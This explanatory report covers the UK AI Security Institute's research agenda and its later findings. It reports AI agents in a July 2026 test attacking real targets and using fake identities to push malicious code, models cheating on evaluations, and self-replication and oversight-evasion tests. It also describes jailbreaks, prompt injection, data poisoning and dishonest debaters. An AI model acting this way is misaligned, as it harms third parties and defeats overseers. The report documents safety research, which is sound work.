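# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda

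## What is the agenda, and why did AISI publish it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It tests the most capable AI systems, often before the public can use them, and looks for ways to make them safer. On 6 May 2025 AISI published a research agenda that describes the dangers the institute studies, how it measures them and the technical remedies it hopes to develop.

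AISI tests AI models but doesn't have a regulator's powers. It cannot require a company to hand over a model or to withhold one from release, so it depends on companies agreeing to work with it. This was still the case on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

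The AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023. This history comes from *Nate Burnikell*, the UK government's official biography of one of the institute's current leaders. On its home page, the institute calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. By June 2026, it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

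The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belonged to for most of its existence, published the agenda. Burnham's government broke up DSIT in July 2026. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that AISI moved to the Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, though AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department at the end of November 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes as the field advances. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some evaluations run automatically over a fixed set of tasks, while in others experts probe the model themselves. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with an example of the second kind, in which four experts in a government building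 in London tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax and turned to a custom algorithm when it refused.

The anthrax test concerns misuse, where a person intends the harm and uses the AI system as a tool. In loss of control, the system itself acts against what its developers and users want, or acts harmfully with nobody able to step in. The two problems need different remedies. A developer can fight misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, or giving the riskier abilities only to people it has vetted. These measures are designed to guard against users, so they don't help much if the model is the source of the harm.

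### The change of name

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications: the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

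How much this changed is debatable, and the government's statements support both views. In the same announcement, Kyle promised a "renewed focus" and said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name better fit the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

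Kyle also wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) assigned work on bias to other parts of the department, chiefly the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the government's work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly). Kyle had also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", meaning whether or not the developer releases the model's trained parameters for others to download. Kyle ended the letter by warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. So loss of control stayed within the remit, though the February announcement did not include it in its list of examples.

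Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called the institute's renaming a significant change in Britain's approach to AI safety. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted a critic who was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. The critic also feared that the government would neglect AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, some of which it had earlier promised to tackle through the institute.

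The agenda, published less than three months later, counts against Meyer's headline. Meyer described the institute's original aims as tackling security risks such as AI-made chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control over a superintelligence. The agenda covers both, the second at length. The critic in UKAuthority was more accurate. None of the agenda's risk areas concerns bias, and the societal risks that AISI proposed to track include neither inequality nor the environment. They do include jobs, under threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. That item belongs to a line of work that AISI described as new for 2025, so AISI was adding to its remit as well as narrowing it.

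### The document of 6 May 2025

There were two sets of reasons for publishing the agenda. The ministerial one was about public confidence in AI. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a briefing from the technology industry's trade association, includes a statement by Kyle that the public would trust AI's potential only if the government dealt with the risks. The agenda opens with the same idea, discussing economic growth and better public services before danger.

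The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Our Research Agenda* that it wanted to show which risks and solutions it put first, draw other research bodies into the same work, encourage funding for the field, and hear from possible collaborators. It was also recruiting. The introduction promises an outline of hiring priorities, and the last lines direct readers to open jobs. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, gave techUK much the same reasons, adding that the institute wanted to share its thinking where it could and develop a common rigour across the field. Much of the document therefore reads as an invitation to other researchers. AISI called it "a snapshot in time" and gave none of its future objectives a deadline or a numerical target, so a reader in late 2026 can check whether AISI did what it planned, but seldom whether it did so on time.

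The document has two halves, risk research and solutions research. The first covers what AI systems can do and how that could cause harm. It includes two workstreams on measurement, which support all the others. The second half is about countermeasures.

| Part | Workstream | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk area | Cyber Misuse | AI that supports or carries out attacks on computer systems |
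| Risk area | Dual-use Science | Misuse of AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks (AISI published no details) |
| Risk area | Criminal Misuse | AI that supports or carries out other kinds of crime |
| Risk area | Autonomous Systems | Misuse that escalates out of control, and AI that does harm without meaningful human oversight |
| Risk area | Societal Resilience | Risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and institutions |
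| Risk area | Human Influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people |
| Measurement | Science of Evaluations | Making tests of AI accurate, robust and useful for decisions |
| Measurement | Capabilities Post-Training | Bringing out a model's best performance, so that tests do not underrate it |
| Solutions | Safeguard Analysis | Technical measures that stop people from misusing or hijacking AI |
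| Solutions | Control | Measures that keep an AI system safe even if its aims are wrong |
| Solutions | Alignment | Making AI systems that do not attempt to cause harm |

AISI describes nearly all of these in the same format. A section opens with a problem statement and a research focus, then describes methods, and ends with future objectives. Most sections also include an example of the team's past or current work. Societal Resilience has no example because it is new, and Capabilities Post-Training also lacks one. AISI introduces every list of future objectives with the same caution that the list is a sample and may grow as experts and government priorities require.

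The two halves overlap. The Cyber Misuse team, for instance, sits in the risk half but also works on mitigations, such as sets of harmful and harmless requests that developers can use to decide what a model should refuse. The risk areas also don't divide cleanly into misuse and loss of control. Autonomous Systems covers some of both by definition, and Societal Resilience includes harms that involve neither, such as people relying too heavily on AI or markets becoming unstable when many AI agents interact.

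### How AISI chose, and what it left out

AISI named three factors it used to set priorities. It looked for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI capabilities particularly worsen. Among possible solutions, it favoured those that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

The second factor leaves much of the harm from cheap, ordinary AI to other organisations. A biased system for sorting job applications, for example, may do real damage without being anywhere near the frontier. The factor would probably have made bias a lower priority even without the political decision about it.

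But these factors cannot fully explain why AISI chose the six areas. AISI introduced the factors with the word "including", so there were others, and it did not show how each area scored or why it chose these six over alternatives. It also said that it had adjusted the programme over time to fit government and international priorities and changes in the technology. Criminal Misuse looks like an example. Ministers had announced the team in February, and in May AISI still described it as uncertain which kinds of crime AI was most likely to increase and what the consequences would be. Those questions are reasonable to study, but the uncertainty suggests that the decision to study criminal misuse came before the evidence that it was among the gravest risks.

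The most important omission is Dual-use Science, meaning scientific ability that can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison. AISI listed the area second of six but stated in a footnote that it would give no details. It also said that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive.

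The reason is easy to accept, since a detailed account of how to test for help with biological weapons would itself be of some use to someone seeking that help. But it means the agenda gives the least detail on the danger that the government put first when it explained the new name. Other documents add a little information. Kyle told Onwurah that AISI assessed the scientific capabilities of AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and The Star's description of the anthrax session shows that such testing was going on in May 2026. Neither source gives outsiders enough information to judge how good the work is.

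### The post of March 2025

AISI had already published most of the reasoning behind the solutions half of the agenda in a March 2025 blog post, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The post starts from the claim that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is developing measures to contain the risks. It presents the three solutions teams as a sequence, with each addressing a weakness in the previous team's approach.

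Safeguards against misuse come first. They are designed with human attackers in mind, and AISI pointed out that they are not built to resist a model deliberately working to get round them. Control addresses this with protocols that should hold even if the model is trying to subvert them, for example by having other AI systems monitor it and people audit whatever looks suspicious. As AISI understood these methods then, they do not work reliably past a certain level of capability, because the job becomes too hard for the human auditors. For systems beyond that level, AISI looked to alignment, which tries to ensure that the system does not attempt the harm at all.

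The May agenda kept the same teams and division of labour, and repeated a passage on attacks by third parties almost word for word. It mostly added detail, such as worked examples and longer lists of objectives. In March AISI had described a broad field of alignment problems that it wanted to fund, but in May its alignment team proposed to start with the honesty of AI systems. In the post, AISI also announced a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profits. It said that it had spent the previous year building evaluations and would now expand its research on mitigations.

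In March 2025, AISI said the gap was "growing fast" but gave no measurement of it. Its leaders returned to the subject in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026, which he read from at a parliamentary committee the next day. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The wording is more cautious than in 2025, but the grounds for worry are more specific. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and AISI's leaders saw evidence that this is speeding up development. They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,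 calls for global action*, 2026).

### Who leads AISI now, and whether a newer agenda exists

The letter came from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) lists both as director. However, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), which reported both appointments in August, lists de Zoete as director and Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and led the setting up of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce and later, as deputy director of AISI's research unit, set its research strategy.

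They took over after several changes in AISI's leadership. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior post in DSIT, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont would replace him. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Leung, who had spoken for the agenda at its launch, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

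The new leadership had published no new agenda by early December 2026. In June the AI Security Institute still presented the 2025 text as its most recent agenda, the text was unchanged in August, and the web page with the November letter links to the same address. In October AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*), but this covers only one part of the agenda. Its next large publication may instead be about new international standards, since the Prime Minister's Office has said that AISI will publish details of them for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

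## Which risks did it put first, and how did it plan to measure them?

AISI numbered its six risk areas and put cyber misuse first, though it didn't call the order a ranking. Most teams describe how an AI system could contribute to serious harm, work out which abilities it would need, and build tests for those abilities. A high score means that one obstacle to the harm has gone, but judging how much more likely the harm has become is a separate step.

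AISI published many of the early results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems since 2023. The report does not name the models or companies behind AISI's own test results, so outsiders can follow the trend but cannot check a particular developer's record.

### Cyber misuse

By May 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding weaknesses in software and developing malware. These tests are quick enough to run before a model's release, but they often underestimate the most it can do. AISI therefore added expert probing, in which cyber security and AI specialists work together to find the hardest task they can get a model to do. They also try to find the least human help that an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, needs to finish a job.

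AISI was still planning two other methods. The first was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. The second was comparison with people. AISI wanted to test experts on its tasks to check how hard the tasks were, and to compare unskilled people who had AI with unskilled people who had only the internet. The latter comparison would show whether AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks, as well as helping skilled attackers.

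Timing the experts let AISI compare models on a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that it completes at a given success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI expected it to succeed on 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled the test tasks.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. At the revised rate, the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

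The evidence for rapid growth is good, but the exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use this set of tasks to find that model's limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

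Other groups' data give similar figures. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the data of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested offensive cyber skills with the help of ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

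AISI has built its simulated networks too. In one of them, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. In late 2025 AISI still said that models struggled with this kind of challenge. By May 2026 a version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending either network, so AISI could not say how well the models would do against a well-guarded one. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, still drew a strong conclusion about the overall trend in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

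These abilities spread when developers release open-weight (downloadable) models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and ten runs through a simulated network called The Last Ones, then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the tasks, but only one from November 2025 on the network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has so few simulated networks.

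This method measures only how far open-weight models lagged in the past. GLM-5.2 caught up with models released before Mythos Preview, and AISI did not predict when an open-weight model would match the jump of April 2026. AISI also tested only cyber skills. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

### Dual-use science

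AISI withheld its plans for chemical and biological risks in 2025 but has since published some results. It wrote more than 280 difficult, open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook these experts in both subjects during 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score in biology was about 60% higher than the experts' score.

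A model that answers questions well may not help a novice do something, so AISI also compared groups of people. Non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, not the 94% you would get by multiplying the success rate by 4.7. AISI gave neither group's success rate, so the practical size of the effect is unclear.

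Good instructions also don't guarantee success in the laboratory. AISI reported, without giving figures, that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model helped, since people who ask more questions may simply be more determined.

### Criminal misuse

The agenda's example for this area is a test of whether models agree to help with crime. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and other parts of government wrote a set of requests, some plainly harmful and others with possible innocent uses. One was for advice on running an embezzlement scheme without a company's auditors noticing. AISI expanded the set by rewording and repeating the requests, then gave them to various models. Another language model graded each answer as "substantial", "unsubstantial" or "refusal". A high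 share of substantial answers suggests that the developer hasn't trained the model well enough to refuse.

AISI admitted three limits:

- The test used only text, so it did not cover cloned voices or faked images, which could help a fraudster impersonate someone.
- It was "single-shot", with one request and one answer. Real criminals can rephrase a request or ask follow-up questions.
- It measured only compliance. A detailed answer could count as substantial even if it was no more useful to a criminal than an internet search.

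To deal with the last of these, AISI planned to set longer tasks and compare the models with people using internet search. In early 2026, it published a framework for measuring how much help models give in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, rather than whether they agree to help. The tests cover only text, but AISI began to look at speech separately in February 2026 through a partnership with the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

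### Autonomous systems

To find out whether an AI system could escape human control, AISI's Autonomous Systems team splits that outcome into smaller abilities that it can test one at a time, because letting a system try to escape would be unsafe. The team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could have caused it. It then diagrams the abilities behind a failure, dividing each into the smaller ones it depends on until they are small enough to test, often on a mock website or network.

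RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI released shortly before the agenda, applies this approach to the risk that an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The system would have to obtain a model's trained parameters, get computing power, install the copy there and keep it running. Each of these steps breaks down into smaller ones. Getting computing power, for instance, may require money, and therefore the ability to pass the identity checks that financial services use. AISI described 50 tasks in the agenda and believed that no other benchmark covered this risk so fully.

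Scores on RepliBench have risen fast. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. The top scores AISI published for each stage of replication were 80% for obtaining the parameters, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for installing the copy and 70% for keeping it running.

A real attempt would have to pass all four stages in a row. If the stages were independent, the scores would imply about a 22% chance of success. This is probably too high, because the top scores may belong to different models, the tasks are simplified, and a real system would also have to avoid detection. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself. That judgement is now a year old and predates Mythos Preview.

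The team also studies whether models could evade the oversight that developers place on them.

### Human influence

The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed three concerns about AI's influence on people: open persuasion or deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. It mostly studies these risks through research on people. Its example is a game in which a detective questions another player by chat to work out that player's gender, while the other player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. AISI built a chatbot that can play both roles, to measure how well it reads and misleads people.

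The largest result so far is a study of political persuasion that AISI published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. About 77,000 people gave their views on political issues before and after conversations with AI models, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, the team gave open models of different sizes the same further training.

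AISI explained that training a model specifically to persuade affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. In one method, a second model predicts which of several possible replies will persuade the user most, and the chatbot sends that one. This let small open models rival larger and more expensive ones, so persuasive AI is affordable for people with modest budgets. Telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, but it also made their claims less accurate.

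The results of a separate AISI study were somewhat reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. These results are compatible with the persuasion study, because that study tested models instructed to persuade, while the voters were looking for information. AISI noted that other researchers have found that AI increased belief in misinformation.

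AISI has also followed up its concern about emotional bonds with a survey of 2,028 people, representative of the UK population. It found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. The survey measured how common such use is but did not measure how much harm it does.

### Societal resilience

In this new line of work, the AI Security Institute proposed to track six large-scale risks:

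- people relying too heavily on AI
- markets or communications becoming unstable because many AI agents interact
- harm to health or security from unreliable AI output
- economic instability from changes in the labour market
- AI built into the core systems of critical infrastructure
- the mass spread of AI-generated content

AISI listed its resilience work under risks and said it would identify remedies only after it had evidence about those risks. It planned to start by using data, interviews and field observation to find out how people and organisations use AI.

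In an early study of finance, AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed servers that give AI agents access to financial tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level an agent can only read data from a trusted source, while at the higher levels it can transfer assets. The share of new servers that allowed agents to act grew between December 2024 and July 2025. On 26 March 2026, AISI published a much larger analysis of the tasks that agents perform, covering 177,000 agent tools.

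Counting tools is a practical way to monitor a market where companies seldom publish what their agents do. But a published tool may have few users, and the finance study did not check whether the servers worked as their publishers described. AISI also reported a pilot study in February 2026 as part of its work on jobs. The study, with the government's new Future of Work Unit, looks at how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks.

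### Bringing out a model's best performance

All these tests can underrate a model if testers use it badly. A model may do poorly when given a single question but succeed with better instructions, the right software tools and several hours to work. The Capabilities Post-Training team tries to close that gap through elicitation. It refines prompts, builds tools for specialised jobs, tries different agent designs and trains some models further.

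AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and agent design around one leading model, without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original agent needed. Test results therefore depend on this setup and the token budget as well as on the model, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

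Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may pass a test without the skill the test is meant to measure, so evaluators have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

### Statistics for small samples

The Science of Evaluations team checks the methods behind claims made by AISI and other organisations. One of its main problems is a shortage of data. Long tasks are expensive to design and run, so researchers often have to judge a model on a handful of results.

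If a model solves 6 of 10 tasks, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 60%, but luck could have affected the result a lot. One common 95% interval includes every true rate *p* for which the observed 0.6 lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10). At *p* = 0.31, the standard error is about 0.146, so 1.96 standard errors is about 0.29, roughly the distance from 0.31 to 0.6. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.83, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 successes in 100 tasks, it would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

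Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 on the same network. GPT-5.5's interval, about 11% to 60%, overlaps so much with Mythos Preview's that these attempts alone cannot establish which model is better at the attack.

AISI responds by pooling evidence across tasks and models. In the same month as the agenda, it released a tool for this called HiBayES, which uses hierarchical Bayesian modelling to treat each result as part of a group of related results. If a model solves 6 of 10 tasks of one kind, but its record elsewhere and the record of similar models suggest 40%, the estimate will fall between 40% and 60%. The fewer results there are for the task itself, the closer the estimate moves to the group's average. This usually narrows the uncertainty, but it depends on the grouped tasks and models being similar. If a new model is unusually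 strong at a task, the estimate could be too low until enough direct results come in.

### The incident of July 2026

One of AISI's own cyber tests produced evidence about autonomous behaviour, which AISI had not been looking for. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

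The agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure their full ability. Some runs also contained an error that made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so that error cannot be the whole explanation. AISI accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

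The rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. Still, it had never before seen deception and autonomy so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* placed the case among several recent tests that had exposed gaps in how people monitor and contain agents.

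AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests while they run, reviewed how it designs them, and resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) concluded that failures of alignment in the models had contributed to what had happened. In simulations testing for similar behaviour, AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

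## What remedies did it propose, and how far have they come?

AISI's three solutions teams work on different problems but share a method, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The writer starts with a main claim, for example that an AI agent will not sabotage the research it helps with, and breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true. The writer keeps dividing these claims until evidence can settle each one.

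For the most capable AI systems, much of that evidence doesn't exist yet. AISI therefore publishes sketches of safety cases that mark where evidence is missing, and turns each gap into a research problem. One sketch needed a way to find the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. In the agenda, AISI presented this as a problem that researchers who study the insides of neural networks could work on without decoding a whole network.

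Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and some specialists think AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at York, argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases, including AISI's, mostly justify releasing a finished model. They pointed out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests of the finished engine are only part of the argument for its safety. The criticism fits AISI's early template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, because the template relies on test results. It applies less to AISI's alignment work, which is mostly about how developers train a model.

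At least one developer now wants to use safety cases during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

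### Safeguards against misuse and hijacking

A developer can use the most safeguards when it hosts the model on its own computers. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users, and screen inputs and outputs with a second model. AISI's Safeguard Analysis team attacks these defences by hand and with automated methods, then tells developers what it finds. For example, it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which do this kind of screening.

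The agenda's example of this work is AgentHarm, a set of tests that AISI published at a machine-learning conference in 2025. It tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task over several steps, whereas earlier research had mostly tested whether a chatbot would answer a harmful question. Leading models were "surprisingly compliant" even when nobody tried to trick them. Simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's training to refuse, worked on agents too. The jailbroken agents could still do the task competently, which matters because a jailbreak that left the model confused would be of little use to a criminal.

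Hosted models could still be jailbroken in 2026. In February AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so one success can enable a whole class of misuse. A defence can still be worthwhile if breaking it takes a lot of skill and money, so AISI planned to measure how much of each an attack requires, as well as how much defences inconvenience ordinary users.

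Other attacks come from a third party rather than the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. An attacker can also plant material in a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. In October 2025 AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, suggested that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Developers train on far more text than people can check, so they would need automated ways to find poisoned data or limit its effect.

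Open-weight models are harder still to protect, because anyone who downloads one can switch off outside filters and train away its refusals. The remaining option is to keep the model from acquiring the dangerous ability, for instance by removing certain material from its training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and reported in October 2026 that filtering the data weakened the targeted ability without broadly damaging the model. But the protection did not necessarily last once someone trained the model further. Filtering may therefore make misuse harder, but a developer can't rely on it to stop a group with the data and skill to restore the ability.

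For models that may themselves be trying to cause harm, AISI's control team tests its methods in replicas of AI companies' infrastructure.

### Why alignment began with honesty

AISI proposed alignment for AI systems too capable to control, though it acknowledged that no reliable way to align them existed. The day after the agenda came out, it published a longer post on how its Alignment Team would look for one. The team chose to work on honesty first.

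Its main reason was that many routes to large-scale harm depend on deception. An AI system that hides what it knows can get past most other checks, but people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. Honest systems could also help with other alignment research without the risk of sabotage. Honesty is also a comparatively manageable target because researchers can define it fairly precisely and sometimes check it.

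The team's first safety case, however, defined honesty as giving correct answers. That is easier to formalise, but an honest system can still be mistaken. The team listed finding a better definition as an open problem, partly because a system that only has to be honest might need less computing power than one that has to be right.

### How debate could reward true answers

Developers often train models by having people rate their answers. This stops working when the answers are too complex for people to judge. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to reward correct behaviour even then. AISI's team began with debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, before Irving became AISI's chief scientist. Two AI systems debate a question, a human judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner.

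The judge in a debate doesn't have to understand the whole question. Suppose one AI system writes a large piece of software and a second looks for faults. The second claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing its steps, and the second challenges a single step, which relies on a shared software library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up. If the second system can always steer the debate towards a real fault, the first will lose whenever it writes faulty code.

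Examining the full tree of arguments and replies would take far too long, so a debate follows one path through it. Proponents hope that strong debaters choose their moves by anticipating the rest of the tree, much as experts do in Go, where one game can teach us something about moves that neither player made.

The team wanted to support this hope with what it calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a process such as training, given enough resources, will produce a system that meets a stated standard. The resources include good human judgements, training time and a large enough neural network. Such a proof shows that the system is honest only if training works as assumed, so the team also needs evidence that real training does. It thought that experiments on today's models alone might provide too little evidence about much stronger ones, and that a complete formal proof of a system's behaviour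 might be too hard.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

The original theory of debate was encouraging, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When their computing power is realistically limited, a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

Suppose, for example, that a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a practical time. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but to win he has to point to a range with a factor in it, and he can't. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it will probably be true, and the judge will side with her.

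This problem also occurred in early debate experiments with people, so it isn't only theoretical. One earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, but that loses most of the time debate saves.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offered another solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows:

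1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that the subclaims are true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and the reward increases with the size of the error. She also earns an initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer.

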